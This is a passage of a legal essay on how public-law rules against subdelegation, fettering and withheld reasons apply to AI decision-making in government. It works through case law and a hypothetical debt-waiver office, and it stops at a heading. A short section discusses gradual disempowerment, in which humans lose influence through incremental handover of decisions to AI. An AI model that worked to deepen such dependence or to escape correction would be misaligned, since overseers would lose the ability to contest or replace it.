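# Public-law limits on delegating discretion, applied to decisions made by AI

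## Discretion, delegation and the question AI raises

Public law governs how the state uses its powers, and much of it concerns discretion, the legal power to choose between outcomes where the law does not dictate the answer. A minister who may refuse a licence has discretion, as does a benefits official who may write off a debt. Courts in the United Kingdom, the United States, Australia and Canada have long limited when officials may hand their judgment to someone else, tie it in advance to a fixed policy, or withhold their reasons. The judges who developed these limits had human deputies and paper policies in mind, but public bodies now use software that can recommend, draft or make a decision.

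Legislatures can fix the answer in advance for some matters, but not for most. Lord Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*, a lecture that the UK Supreme Court judge gave to government lawyers, quotes a standard textbook: "relatively little can be done merely by passing Acts of Parliament". There are too many details, and too many of them emerge only when someone applies. McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, a study of Canadian law, adds that legislators often know any rule they wrote would fall short, so they leave the choice to someone closer to the facts and expect that person's experience to fill in the meaning. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, gives the simpler reason that discretion lets an agency fit the outcome to a person's circumstances.

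A statute gives discretion to a particular minister, board or office-holder, and the choice is usually deliberate. Ministers answer to Parliament, and boards tend to exist for their expertise. McCann recounts that the Canadian Parliament of the early 1900s set up expert boards for railways, grain supply and international water boundaries because the Cabinet lacked the capacity and expertise to deal with them. Sales worries that a named decision-maker who lets others decide may also avoid the accountability that came with the job.

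Even a very wide discretion carries duties. A Newfoundland and Labrador statute lets the minister refuse a fish-processing licence "without assigning a reason". McCann contrasts this with the maxim of Canadian public law that there is no "absolute and untrammelled" discretion. McCann infers from the maxim that applicants have no right to a particular outcome, but do have a right to have someone exercise the discretion in good faith and with attention to what matters in the case.

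### The debt-waiver office

A hypothetical debt-waiver office "may waive a debt where recovery would cause undue hardship" under its statute. It receives 40,000 applications a year and has ten officials to decide them, each working 1,600 hours a year. That leaves an average of 24 minutes per application for an official to open the file, read the applicant's letter and bank statements, decide and write back. Training and telephone calls also have to fit into that time.

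The office's one-line power contains several kinds of question, which lawyers and software designers both tend to run together.

Some of an official's decisions are findings of fact, such as what an applicant earns or whether she supports two children. The official answers these questions using evidence, which may be strong or weak, and a wrong answer is a mistake whatever the official's intentions.

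"Undue hardship", by contrast, calls for an evaluative judgment, in which an official assesses agreed facts against a standard that can't be expressed in numbers. Two careful officials could agree on every figure in the file and still disagree about whether the hardship is undue. Sales gives "of good character" and "danger to the community" as examples of such standards in other statutes.

The word "may" leaves an official who has found undue hardship with a choice to make, for instance where the applicant ran up the debt by lying to the office. This choice is discretion in the strict sense. If Parliament replaced "may" with "must", the official would lose that discretion but would still have to make the evaluative judgment about hardship.

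A duty with one right answer leaves no room for discretion. McCann gives the example of Vancouver's dog licence. Once the owner has supplied the required information and paid, the city has to issue the licence, and a court can order it to do so if it delays. The city also imposes muzzle and security requirements on dogs with a known propensity to attack without provocation, and a clerk can't apply that test by checking a form. A single statute often contains both kinds of question. Canada's income tax Act of 1917 set out a formula for the tax, but the minister had to decide what allowance for depreciation was reasonable before anyone could apply the formula.

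Official guidance doesn't always keep these categories apart. The Ombudsman lists the "fit and proper person" test among the signs of a discretion. In its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts Australia's federal statutes, groups discretions and evaluative tests together as decisions that involve judgment, and contrasts both with decisions on objective criteria. That grouping is sensible enough for an agency that only wants to know when to call a lawyer, but it is too coarse for working out what an office may assign to software. Software could establish an applicant's income without assessing hardship, and it could suggest whether there is hardship while leaving the discretion conferred by "may" to an official.

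### What judicial review examines

Someone who thinks a public body has misused its discretion can ask for judicial review, in which a court checks whether the body made its decision lawfully. According to *Judicial review*, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's official guide to the procedure in England and Wales, the court looks at how the body reached its decision and will not substitute its own preferred decision. A body that loses may be able to make the same decision again, as long as it does so lawfully.

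Sales groups the possible errors under three main heads: the body may have exceeded its legal powers, followed an unfair procedure, or reached a result outside the range of reasonable responses. In some cases the court also considers whether the decision was proportionate. The third head, irrationality, comes closest to the merits of the decision, and courts seldom uphold a claim on it. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, calls it a very high bar. The bans on improper delegation and on fettering discretion belong mostly to the rules on how a decision-maker must decide.

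Suppose the debt-waiver office installs a system that spots undue hardship more reliably than its ten officials do. That greater reliability doesn't by itself make the decisions lawful, because a court on judicial review examines whether the right person made the decision in a proper way, not whether the decision was correct. It is still an excellent policy argument for the system, and it may influence which remedy a court grants.

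The procedure also depends on a court being able to find out how a decision was made without much investigation. Claimants must normally start within three months. Judges seldom hear witnesses or order a public body to hand over documents, and rely instead on its duty to explain itself candidly. Sales doubts that all of this will work for opaque software without adjustment. The Law Commission (2025), which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, goes further. Its *14th programme of Law Reform* describes judicial review as "not well-suited" to decisions that public bodies make with automated systems.

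### Three kinds of software

Automated decision-making, or ADM, is the use of software to make decisions or a substantial part of them. Sales applies this very broad term to both advanced AI and a computerised decision tree that leads an official through a form. At least three kinds of system need to be distinguished, because they handle an applicant's file quite differently.

The oldest kind applies fixed rules. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), an Australian consultation paper, gives the example of a payment that an agency must approve for anyone over 18. The program reads the applicant's date of birth from an identity document and approves the payment if the applicant is old enough. Most of the Australian federal government's ADM was of this kind at the time. In the debt-waiver office, a fixed-rule system might waive every debt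 below a set sum for anyone whose income is below a set threshold. A person would have chosen both numbers, and anyone with access to the code could read them.

A scoring system learns patterns from past cases and estimates how well a new one fits them, so it has no such line to read. The Department imagines a payment that an agency must make for any "charitable purpose", where a program infers from earlier applications and decisions whether the latest application qualifies. Real systems have often produced risk ratings instead. Sales cites a Home Office tool that graded applications for UK entry visas and significantly affected their outcomes. In the debt-waiver office, a score from 0 to 100 might measure how closely an application resembles those that officials granted before. It would reproduce those officials' good and bad habits, and even its programmers might be unable to explain why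 one applicant got 43. It would also leave out any fact that nobody had thought to record as data.

The newest kind is a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can read and write ordinary prose, or an agent, which is a language model that can also act on its own, for example by opening records or sending letters. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo 2025) describes these systems as capable of the "research, analysis, and writing" that make up governing. Given a file at the debt-waiver office, an agent could read in the applicant's letter that her mother moved in after a stroke, check the bank statements for the costs, consult the office's guidance, and write a two-page decision that reads like a good official's, concluding that recovery would cause undue hardship.

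Much of the legal writing on ADM addresses the two older kinds. Sales describes systems that apply rigid criteria and a single statistical model to every case, and McCann says an algorithm contains "pre-programmed meaning" that shuts out alternatives. These descriptions fit a threshold or a score, but they fit less well when a system can respond to a stroke nobody planned for. In November 2025, Sales also considered AI ill-adapted to evaluative judgments, "certainly at the moment". That objection weakens as models improve. McCann's main objection is that even if a machine's decisions were indistinguishable from an official's, no one would have exercised the discretion that the legislature asked for. This argument is more durable because it does not depend on performance, though it is also harder to prove.

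Any of these systems can make a decision alone or contribute to one that a person makes. The Attorney-General's Department lists several arrangements, from a program that only retrieves data from a database to one that recommends a decision, which an official then signs without significant analysis. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that UK law treats the two situations differently. Since February 2026, people subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data have had specific safeguards, including a right to human intervention. Those safeguards do not apply when a person is meaningfully involved, even if the AI's output largely shaped the result.

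The 24 minutes matter because officials keep their formal power but lose the time to use it if the office's managers set a target that officials can only meet by accepting what the software proposes. McCann warns that such throughput targets may push decision-makers to decide against their own opinions, or to stop forming opinions at all.

Governments already use automated decision-making (ADM) routinely. The Public Law Project's *Public law litigation in the automated state* reports that the British charity's register listed 55 algorithmic tools used in administrative decisions as of 2025. In Australia, the Attorney-General's Department found 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise ADM. The UK has no specific legal framework for ADM, and the Law Commission considers it unresolved whether a public body may lawfully use an ADM system to discharge a particular statutory function.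 New Zealand has no overarching law either. Its minister of justice asked for a review in April 2026, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026).

### What institutions must keep

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over society through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI, with no sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this loss could become irreversible, since institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work and thought. The hypothesis is contested, for example in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026).

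The debt-waiver office is a small example of the kind of transfer described in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). Nobody there would vote to give up control over who gets relief. The office would buy a tool to summarise letters, then let it suggest an outcome, then stop replacing officials who retire. Each step would save money and probably shorten the queue. The paper locates the danger of extensive delegation in growing dependence, combined with the loss of practical ways to contest or replace the systems. Can institutions use old rules about handing over judgment to work out what they must keep?

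There is some reason to hope that public-law limits on delegating discretion can help govern decisions made by AI. Caputo observes that legislatures and courts have long supervised agencies that know more than they do and may drift from their purpose. People who supervise a capable AI system are in roughly the same position. An obvious reason for doubt is that these limits mainly protect a legislature's choice of decision-maker, and a legislature can choose a computer.

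The three rules concern different parts of a decision. Limits on subdelegation, meaning the passing on of a power that a statute has already delegated, concern who decides. The rule against fettering concerns whether the decision-maker's mind is open. An official may follow a policy but must remain willing to depart from it when a case calls for that. Duties to give reasons concern the grounds for a decision. English law has no general duty to give reasons, although a statute or the demands of fairness may impose one. An office can comply with one of these rules while breaking another. An official who personally refuses every applicant under 25 has made the decisions herself, but with a closed mind. A colleague who thinks carefully about each file and then sends a one-line refusal has decided with an open mind but withheld the grounds. A language model might weigh all 40,000 applications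 on their merits and explain every result clearly in two pages, but nobody to whom Parliament gave the power would have decided any of them.

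## When an authority may pass its power to someone else

The limits on subdelegation start from the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, meaning that a delegate may not delegate. It comes from the private law of agency, where a client who asks a broker to sell a house hasn't agreed to let the broker pass the job to someone else. In public law, the legislature is in the client's position and the official is in the broker's. Ahmed's *The Delegation Theory of Judicial Review* extends this idea beyond the maxim, arguing that judicial review as a whole holds administrators to the duties they owe as delegates of Parliament or the Crown.

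Government could not function if courts applied the maxim against delegation literally, because most public decisions are issued in the name of someone who never saw the file. John Willis argued in *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare* (1943) that courts avoid this by treating the maxim as only a presumption about what a statute means. On his account, a court starts by reading the word "personally" into the statute after the name of the authority, but reads in "or any person authorized by it" instead if the statute's language, scope or object supports that reading.

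Courts start by presuming that the named authority must exercise its power "personally", partly because this reading adds nothing to what the legislature wrote, and partly because an official may interfere with someone's rights only if a law permits that particular official to do so. They also assume that the legislature chose the authority for some special aptitude. Willis thought this assumption "wears thin" when a statute names a minister, since everyone knows that "an unknown underling" will exercise the power.

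The court then weighs the value of the named authority's own judgment against that of letting government work as usual. In 1880 an English court let an inspector of nuisances, a local public health officer, send someone else to buy a food sample for testing. In 1936 another court refused to let the General Medical Council leave the discipline of dentists to its executive committee, even though a statute allowed the Council to act through that committee. Willis conceded that this weighing makes results hard to predict, but found that courts usually allowed modern government agencies to delegate. Keyes, in *From Delegatus to the Duty to Make Law*, agrees that the maxim is a presumption and adds that its content has changed over time.

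An authority that only gets help with a decision is not delegating its power. According to Willis, it still exercises the power itself if it controls the decisions closely enough to have considered them itself. This test can be easy to meet. One English council delegated its power over cinemas when it banned every film that lacked a certificate from the British Board of Film Censors. Another council imposed the same condition but kept the right to make exceptions, and a court held that it had not delegated its power. *Delegation of Functions* (Hutchings, 2016) describes a similar ruling from 1976, in which the Court of Appeal accepted the Greater London Council's reliance on the Board although the Council had never banned a film that the Board had passed.

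An authority that delegates a power keeps it and can still decide cases itself. Willis concluded from this that general supervision can't make an unlawful delegation lawful, because an authority normally keeps general supervision when it delegates.

### The dockers' cases

In April 1950, fourteen London lightermen, who moved cargo by barge, refused orders to load sugar outside their customary hours. The port manager suspended them for seven days without pay before the deadline for their explanations had passed. One of them wrote "Tried, condemned, judged and sentenced" in his appeal. Under a 1947 scheme, the power to suspend them belonged to the local dock labour board, which had equal numbers of worker and employer representatives. The board played no part in the suspensions.

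The port manager had disciplined dockers lawfully during the war, and the board let him continue afterwards. In 1947 a union representative proposed that pairs of board members should take over the work. The chairman thought it impracticable for the board to do everything itself, so the port manager kept handling the cases, about 2,000 a year by his estimate. The men learned of these arrangements only when the board disclosed its minutes during their lawsuit.

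In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), the Court of Appeal declared dock workers' suspensions unlawful solely because the port manager had imposed them instead of the board. The men had dropped their argument that their orders were unlawful, and nobody doubted the manager's ability or good faith. Lord Justice Singleton rejected the amount of work as a justification, calling it "no answer". Lord Justice Denning held that a body can rarely delegate a judicial function, and only if the statute allows it expressly or by necessary implication. He also thought the board could manage the work by setting its quorum at two and having one member from each side sit for a week at a time. The board couldn't ratify the suspensions afterwards because it had no power to authorise the manager to impose them in the first place.

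The board's membership probably explains why it couldn't delegate discipline to a port manager better than Denning's label "judicial" does. The scheme gave disciplinary power to workers and employers together, and a port manager, however fair, couldn't provide that balance.

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, applied the same scheme just as strictly in *Vine v National Dock Labour Board* (1957). This time the board had left a docker's dismissal to a disciplinary committee. The committee had no power of its own to dismiss anyone, so the dismissal had no legal effect and the docker was entitled to damages.

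A decision made under an unlawful delegation can still stand, however, because English courts can refuse a remedy. Hutchings finds that they are unlikely to grant an effective remedy unless the fault made a real difference to the decision-making. In 1986 the Court of Appeal let the Monopolies and Mergers Commission's abandonment of a takeover inquiry stand, although the chairman had recommended it without the Commission's authority. The judges had "little doubt" that the Commission would have agreed, and thought that financial markets needed a quick, final answer. The same court was much less lenient in 1989, when an official with neither authority nor relevant experience had signed an order giving a council full control of a man's house.

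### Ministers and their officials

*Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943) concerned a factory that the government requisitioned during the Second World War. The power to requisition belonged to the Commissioners of Works, headed by a minister, but a civil servant made the decision for them. The Court of Appeal rejected Carltona's argument that a commissioner had to decide in person. Its reasoning became known as the Carltona principle, under which a minister's officials may normally exercise the minister's powers.

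Lord Greene gave two reasons in his judgment. The first was the volume of business. Ministers have more functions than any person could attend to, and they had no doubt already made thousands of requisitions. The UK Supreme Court's *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020) quotes his conclusion: "Public business could not be carried on if that were not the case." The second reason was constitutional. A minister answers to Parliament for whatever the department's officials do, and for giving an important matter to someone too junior.

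The government won this case and the dock board lost *Barnard* mostly because they differed in answerability. Volume alone can't explain the results, since the board had some 2,000 disciplinary cases a year. *Medieval institutions and god-like technology*, an essay published by the Bar Council, describes the official as the minister's "alter ego". In law the official's decision is the minister's own, so no delegation takes place, and the minister need not supervise it as closely as an authority that delegates must. In *The Carltona Doctrine and the Recent Amendments to the Interpretation Act*, Molot calls this a special exception for ministers and notes that Canadian judges have qualified it.

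English judges have nevertheless extended similar reasoning to some office-holders who aren't ministers, often with a condition about rank. Hutchings gives two policing examples. In 2007 a court accepted that the head of London's police could let other officers set conditions for demonstrations near Parliament, as long as they were senior enough for the power in question. In 2014 another court allowed a chief constable to have a detective superintendent review a sex offender's indefinite notification requirements.

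*Noon v Matthews*, also from 2014, distinguished policy from its execution. The Conservators of the River Cam met only four times a year. The court held that they couldn't delegate broad policy decisions to their staff, but that their river manager could decide whether to prosecute breaches of the bye-laws. One reason was that a prosecution doesn't determine anyone's rights until a court has heard the case.

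### Where the Carltona principle stops

In 1973 the British government detained Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, without trial in Northern Ireland. He twice tried to escape, and courts convicted him both times. The law let the Secretary of State order the detention of anyone who appeared to him to be a terrorism suspect. A junior minister signed the order, and there was no evidence that the Secretary of State, William Whitelaw, had considered the case. In 2009 Adams learned that a government lawyer had warned in 1974 that a court would probably require the Secretary of State to have considered the detention personally. The UK Supreme Court unanimously held that the law did require this and quashed the convictions.

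Lord Kerr's judgment relies chiefly on the wording of the 1972 legislation. One paragraph let the Secretary of State make a detention order, and a separate paragraph let junior ministers sign an order "of the Secretary of State". There would have been little reason to separate the two tasks if a junior minister could perform both. Lord Kerr also gave weight to the seriousness of a power to detain people without trial, possibly for an unlimited time. The workload was feasible for one person, since Merlyn Rees, who became Secretary of State in 1974, considered every order personally. Lord Kerr contrasted this with *Doody*, in which the courts had let junior ministers set minimum terms for life prisoners. That task had involved 274 cases in 1990 alone, and the prisoners had been tried.

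Lord Kerr also doubted, provisionally, that the law presumes in favour of the Carltona principle. He preferred to examine the legislation's framework, its wording and the gravity of the power in each case. The Bar Council essay objects that an official with an urgent decision to make can't tell in advance whether a power is too grave for the principle to apply. Ekins and Laws, in *Reversing the Supreme Court's judgment in R v Adams*, wanted Parliament to limit the decision's wider consequences. The legal scholar Paul Daly, in *Escape from Carltona?* (2020), a post on the blog Administrative Law Matters, found the decision consistent with earlier cases and unlikely to have far-reaching effects. Daly seems right about the result, because Lord Kerr thought the wording clear enough to displace any presumption. This is less reassuring for officials whose statute doesn't mention who may act.

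UK governments have since tried to undo the ruling through legislation. A rule that rests on Parliament's intention gives limited protection against this, because Parliament can pass a new Act. Two sections of a 2023 Act were designed to reverse the ruling's effect, according to the Oxford Law Faculty's *Professor Richard Ekins' research plays pivotal role in Troubles legislation reform*. The High Court in Belfast found the provisions on these detention orders incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights in 2024, as The Irish Times reported in *New UK legislation moves to block payouts to Gerry Adams* (2025). Hilary Benn, the Northern Ireland Secretary, then proposed a new Bill that would treat junior ministers' orders as having always been the Secretary of State's own. He called the court's interpretation "erroneous" in *The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2025). The Bill was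 still before Parliament in December 2026, when it passed its second reading in the House of Lords, according to The Irish Times' *Troubles legislation passes second reading in House of Lords despite Conservative amendment* (2026).

The High Court of Australia dealt with preparatory work in *Davis v Minister for Immigration* (2023). Australia's Migration Act let the minister replace a tribunal's decision with one more favourable to the applicant, if the minister thought this was in the public interest. The minister had to exercise the power personally but had no duty to consider any particular request. Under ministerial instructions, officials closed requests themselves when they saw no unique or exceptional circumstances. The requests of the two people who went to court never reached the minister.

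A majority of the judges held this unlawful. As Daly explains in *Personal Ministerial Powers, Delegation and Soft Law*, the Act reserved to the minister the decisions both to use the power and not to use it. By judging whether a case was exceptional, officials were in effect deciding where the public interest lay. The judges agreed that the minister could have some sorting mechanism, and three of them said in a joint judgment that it could use objective criteria. For example, officials could presumably have turned away requests that arrived after a fixed date. Justice Steward dissented, calling the existing guidelines "a sensible administrative mechanism". The majority's decision leaves the minister to choose between reading many more files and drafting cruder criteria.

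### Delegating to outsiders

American courts distinguish more sharply between delegating to an agency's own staff and delegating to anyone else. In *U.S. Telecom Association v FCC* (2004), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit reviewed an order of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Congress had told the FCC to decide which parts of the established telephone companies' networks their competitors needed to use. The FCC left important parts of that decision to state regulators, who knew their local markets.

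The court struck down the agency's delegation to state regulators. It held that an agency may delegate to its subordinates unless there is evidence that Congress intended otherwise, but may delegate to outsiders only if Congress has authorised it. State regulators counted as outsiders even though they were public bodies with relevant expertise. The court worried that such delegation would blur responsibility for the decision, and that outsiders might not share the agency's national perspective.

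Under this rule, outsiders may still gather facts and give advice, provided that the agency makes the final decision. An agency may also make its approval depend on another body's, if that condition is reasonable. For instance, it may require local consent before it grants a federal permit. In *FCC v Consumers' Research* (2025), the US Supreme Court accepted a private company's role in calculating a telephone charge because the FCC kept the final say.

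In Europe, *Meroni v High Authority* (1958) arose from a scheme to even out the price of scrap metal. The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had left two bodies under Belgian private law to run much of the scheme. An Italian steel company challenged a demand for payment. The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers, which it could check against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion that amounted to making economic policy. The Court reasoned that delegating such discretion would replace the High Authority's choices with the delegate's and so transfer responsibility to the delegate.

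The Court relaxed this rule in 2014, in a case about the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency. EU legislation let ESMA restrict short selling, a way of betting that the price of a share or other asset will fall, in exceptional circumstances. The UK argued that deciding when and how to intervene involved the kind of discretion that *Meroni* forbade. The Court upheld the power. ESMA could act only if there was a threat to markets or financial stability that national regulators had not adequately addressed. It also had to consult other bodies and review each measure at least every three months, and courts could review its actions.

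ESMA still had judgments to make, since reasonable people can disagree about what threatens financial stability. The case therefore allows an agency some discretion as long as the legislation confines it. But it doesn't justify every delegation by an institution. The legislature had chosen ESMA, a public body, whereas in *Meroni* an executive institution had passed its own power to private bodies.

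### The factors that recur

Courts in all these jurisdictions look first at the statute's words. In *Oladehinde* (1991), an immigration Act expressly barred officials from using three of the Home Secretary's powers. The House of Lords inferred that officials could use another power, to give notice of an intended deportation, because the Act placed no such restriction on it. When a statute is silent, courts rely more on the other factors.

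Judges disagree more about whether the gravity of a power affects who may exercise it. An English judge held in 1976 that gravity made no legal difference, even for a power to ask a court to wind up a company. In *Adams*, Lord Kerr thought this was wrong and treated gravity as evidence of what Parliament intended. In the police cases, courts use gravity to decide how senior the delegate must be.

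Whether an authority may delegate often depends on the delegate's place in the hierarchy. A subordinate has a superior who can give instructions and who answers for the result. An outsider may know more about the subject, but the American court did not accept the state regulators' knowledge as a substitute for Congress's permission.

An arrangement can fall outside the rule against delegation if the authority keeps enough control, because an authority that really makes the decision hasn't delegated it. The English film cases show that little control may be enough on technical matters. In *Davis*, by contrast, the minister had written the instructions but had no control over the individual requests that officials closed.

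A power to revoke the arrangement matters less. The dock board could have taken back its power to discipline at any meeting, but the suspensions were still unlawful. An arrangement the authority couldn't end would presumably be worse, since it would amount to giving the power away.

Necessity is also a factor in many of the English cases. Hutchings reports that the judge in *Noon v Matthews* asked whether delegation was inevitable, and also considered hierarchy, personal qualifications and whether the power was judicial or final. A heavy workload can show that the legislature must have expected delegation, but it can't override a statute that indicates otherwise.

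### Three human delegates for the debt-waiver office

The debt-waiver example can show how these factors apply to people before we ask whether they apply to machines. Suppose the office wants to pass its applications to a junior official, another agency or a contractor.

Delegation to a junior official is the easy case. The statute gives the power to the office, which can act only through its staff. If its director decided all 40,000 applications alone in 1,600 working hours, she would have less than two and a half minutes for each. An English court would very probably find an implied power to delegate, and an American court would presume one. Rank could still matter in the most serious cases. A trainee could probably decide about a debt of £300, but someone more senior might have to decide about a debt whose recovery would make a family lose its home.

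The answer would change if the statute said "the director, personally". Under *Davis*, staff could return applications about debts owed to another body, because that test is objective. They couldn't close an application on the ground that it showed no undue hardship. The director would have to make that judgment herself, and Parliament would have created a scheme that she could hardly run.

Suppose the tax authority offers to decide the applications, since it already knows most people's incomes. The director can't instruct the tax authority's officials and doesn't answer for what they do, even though they work for a public body and may well be better at the work. Under the American rule they are outsiders, much like the state regulators, and the office would need the legislature's permission to let them decide. An English court would also look for a power to delegate in the statute, and the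 Carltona principle wouldn't supply one. The office could still ask the tax authority for income figures, which is ordinary fact-gathering.

It is harder to say how far the office may adopt the tax authority's conclusions. Hutchings contrasts two English cases. In *Lavender*, a court quashed a housing minister's refusal of planning permission because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. In a 2005 case, the Audit Commission automatically rated a London council "weak" after a specialist inspectorate gave its social services zero stars. The Court of Appeal allowed this because the inspectorate's scoring was transparent and objective, and the Commission had adopted it as its own. The debt-waiver office could therefore probably use a published income test that the tax authority applies. But if it refused every applicant whose hardship the tax authority thought bearable,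 it would look much more like the minister in *Lavender*.

A contractor has the weakest claim to decide. Its employees work for a firm that answers to the office only through a contract, and both *Meroni* and the American rule count against giving them discretion. Parliament can authorise contractors to exercise it, and the UK's Deregulation and Contracting Out Act 1994 lets ministers do so for certain functions. Without that authority, the contractor's staff could check bank statements, telephone applicants for missing details and recommend an outcome, but an official would still have to decide whether the hardship was undue and whether to waive the debt.

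The office couldn't solve this problem by asking the contractor for regular statistics. Willis cites an English case in which a local authority had to approve its officers' acts but let them decide independently and report only the number of cases each quarter. The authority had delegated its power and approved none of the acts. A right to cancel the contract at a month's notice wouldn't help the office either, because the contractor would still have made every decision until the contract ended.

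## Whether an AI system is a delegate or a tool

The debt-waiver office might buy software to work through its applications instead of passing them to a contractor. The limits on delegation would then apply only if the software counts as a delegate. An official needs permission to send an applicant's file to a contractor for a decision, but not to add up the applicant's rent on a calculator, because using a calculator delegates nothing. An AI system that reads the file and returns "undue hardship, waive the debt" resembles both the calculator and the contractor in some ways.

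### The thermometer argument

Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, treat machine learning as a tool, like a calculator. A US food safety official may use a thermometer to work out the best temperature for storing fish, and nobody would say the official had delegated anything to the thermometer. They see no difference in principle when an official relies on an algorithm. Their essay *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot* (2017) likewise compares algorithms to the machines that governments have long used for weights and measurements.

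American law limits delegation in two ways. First, under the Constitution, Congress may give an agency power to make rules only if it also supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Courts have accepted principles as vague as acting in the "public interest". A learning algorithm can't run without an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise or minimise, so Coglianese and Lehr reasoned that any goal precise enough for the algorithm must be precise enough for a court. The second limit concerns a statute that gives power to "the Secretary", who then uses an algorithm that Congress didn't mention. They defended this use by arguing that administrators already rely on instruments and junior staff, and can override both.

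Private companies are a more awkward comparison, because the US Supreme Court has called the delegation of lawmaking to them "obnoxious". Coglianese and Lehr thought this objection would not apply to an algorithm, because it has no business interests of its own and officials set its goal, may reject its results and can switch it off. They relied on *Prometheus Radio Project v FCC* (2004), in which the Federal Communications Commission used a private company's audience figures in its rules on how many local radio stations one firm could own. The court found no improper delegation, because the company only measured the market and the Commission still judged the public interest.

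That case supports using software to establish facts. A radio station has a certain number of listeners whether or not anyone counts them, and an applicant has a certain income. But undue hardship isn't a quantity that software can measure. If the debt-waiver office trained a scoring system on past decisions, the system's objective would be to predict what the officials would have decided. Someone would have to choose that objective, which is precise but differs from the one in the statute.

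The argument fits language models even less well. Coglianese and Lehr assumed that people would have to specify the goal and the possible rules before an algorithm could choose among those rules. But an office can now give a language model the statute and guidance and ask it to decide. The instruction can be as vague as "undue hardship" itself, leaving the model to supply the rest of the meaning, as a delegate does.

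In *Around the Black Box*, an article on English law, Casale (2021) disputes the comparison for older learning systems too. A system may pick up a proxy for a factor that its designers meant to exclude. Campaigners alleged, for example, that the Home Office's visa tool used nationality as a proxy for race. In her view, officials can't then claim that the system merely pursues the goal they gave it. She adds that a system may keep changing its own parameters after the agency starts using it. Many systems stay fixed until someone retrains or replaces them, but even these can rely on patterns that no official chose or knows about.

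The power to override a system is also not enough to support the thermometer argument, at least in England, where the dock board lost *Barnard* despite having such a power. American courts more readily allow an agency to delegate to its own subordinates, but the judges in *U.S. Telecom* had no reason to consider whether software counts as a subordinate. Coglianese and Lehr themselves acknowledged that some judges might view government algorithms with "a particular aversion".

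### Authority to decide by machine

Sales argues that nobody can assume the Carltona principle extends from a minister's officials to an automated system, or that a statutory power to delegate to a person permits "delegation" to software. Legislators often haven't considered automated decisions even in recent statutes, and can't have in old ones. He expects little difficulty where a human decision-maker actively decides with AI as an aid, but sees doubt where a system decides alone or where a person supervises it without taking part in individual cases.

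These are a judge's remarks in a lecture, so they don't bind any court, and they allow that a particular statute might supply the necessary authority. Bateman is firmer in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*. He writes that public law by default makes a human being responsible, politically and socially, for the exercise of a statutory power. He advises lawyers to be sceptical about automating such powers until the systems can meet public law's standards.

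Willis's account gives this view some support, since the words that courts read into a silent statute refer to a "person", and software isn't one. But the legislature's silence is weak evidence by itself. The legislation in *Carltona* didn't mention civil servants either. A minister could also answer to Parliament for choosing a bad system, as well as for a bad official. It seems possible for a court to extend the *Carltona* principle to software, but this would be new, and an agency would be taking a risk by relying on it.

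### A letter without a decision

Alternatively, a machine's output may have no legal effect because nobody has decided anything. The Federal Court of Australia reached this conclusion in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest, which it had discretion to do. An official, Ian Celantano, discussed the case by telephone and agreed that Pintarich could have until the end of January to pay the tax itself. According to Celantano's notes, the office would consider the interest in the meantime. He then keyed some details into a computer template for bulk letters, which generated a letter accepting $839,115.43 as a "payout figure" that included interest. Celantano didn't read the letter before it went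 out.

Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed the money from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later said it had sent the letter in error, and in 2016 it agreed to cancel only part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already used its discretion in 2014 and couldn't use it again.

All three appeal judges thought the natural reading of the letter favoured Pintarich, but two of them ruled against him. They held that a decision to cancel interest required "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, and had wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair and that people might be unable to rely on official letters, but thought such mistakes were unlikely to happen often.

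Justice Kerr dissented. He wrote that the expectation of a human mental process might be fast becoming "an artefact of the past", since computers already made decisions in bulk for several departments. He would have asked whether the official's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail that test, but Kerr thought Celantano's letter passed it. He saw no difference between that letter and one that an official dictates and then signs without checking, leaving a typist's error in it. He also worried about the bank, which had lent money after seeing the letter.

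The High Court refused permission for a further appeal in October 2018. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, called the refusal a missed opportunity and doubted that such cases would stay rare. She cited a journalist's count of 29 federal provisions that already authorised computers to make decisions on an official's behalf. This solution works only where the legislature has anticipated the need for it.

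*Pintarich* doesn't establish that an AI system can't make a decision. The software only filled in a form letter, and the official had meant to say something else. The majority also accepted that the requirement of a mental process might not apply to every legal issue. But suppose an Australian debt-waiver office let a language model send out all 40,000 letters, with no official reaching a conclusion and no statute treating the output as an official's. On the majority's reasoning, none of the letters would contain a decision. An applicant whom the model refused would still have an application pending, which might help her a little. But one who received a waiver would still owe the money, so the office could disown its system's mistakes.

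Kerr treats whether a decision exists as a separate question from whether it is lawful. A waiver that looks like a decision would count as one unless a court set it aside, and the lack of an authorised human would be a ground for challenging it. This seems better for people who have to make plans based on official letters. Casale reports that UK law has no equivalent of the mental-process requirement, although Sales expects courts to be asked whether an automated output is legally a "decision".

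### Would the Carltona principle restrain an AI system?

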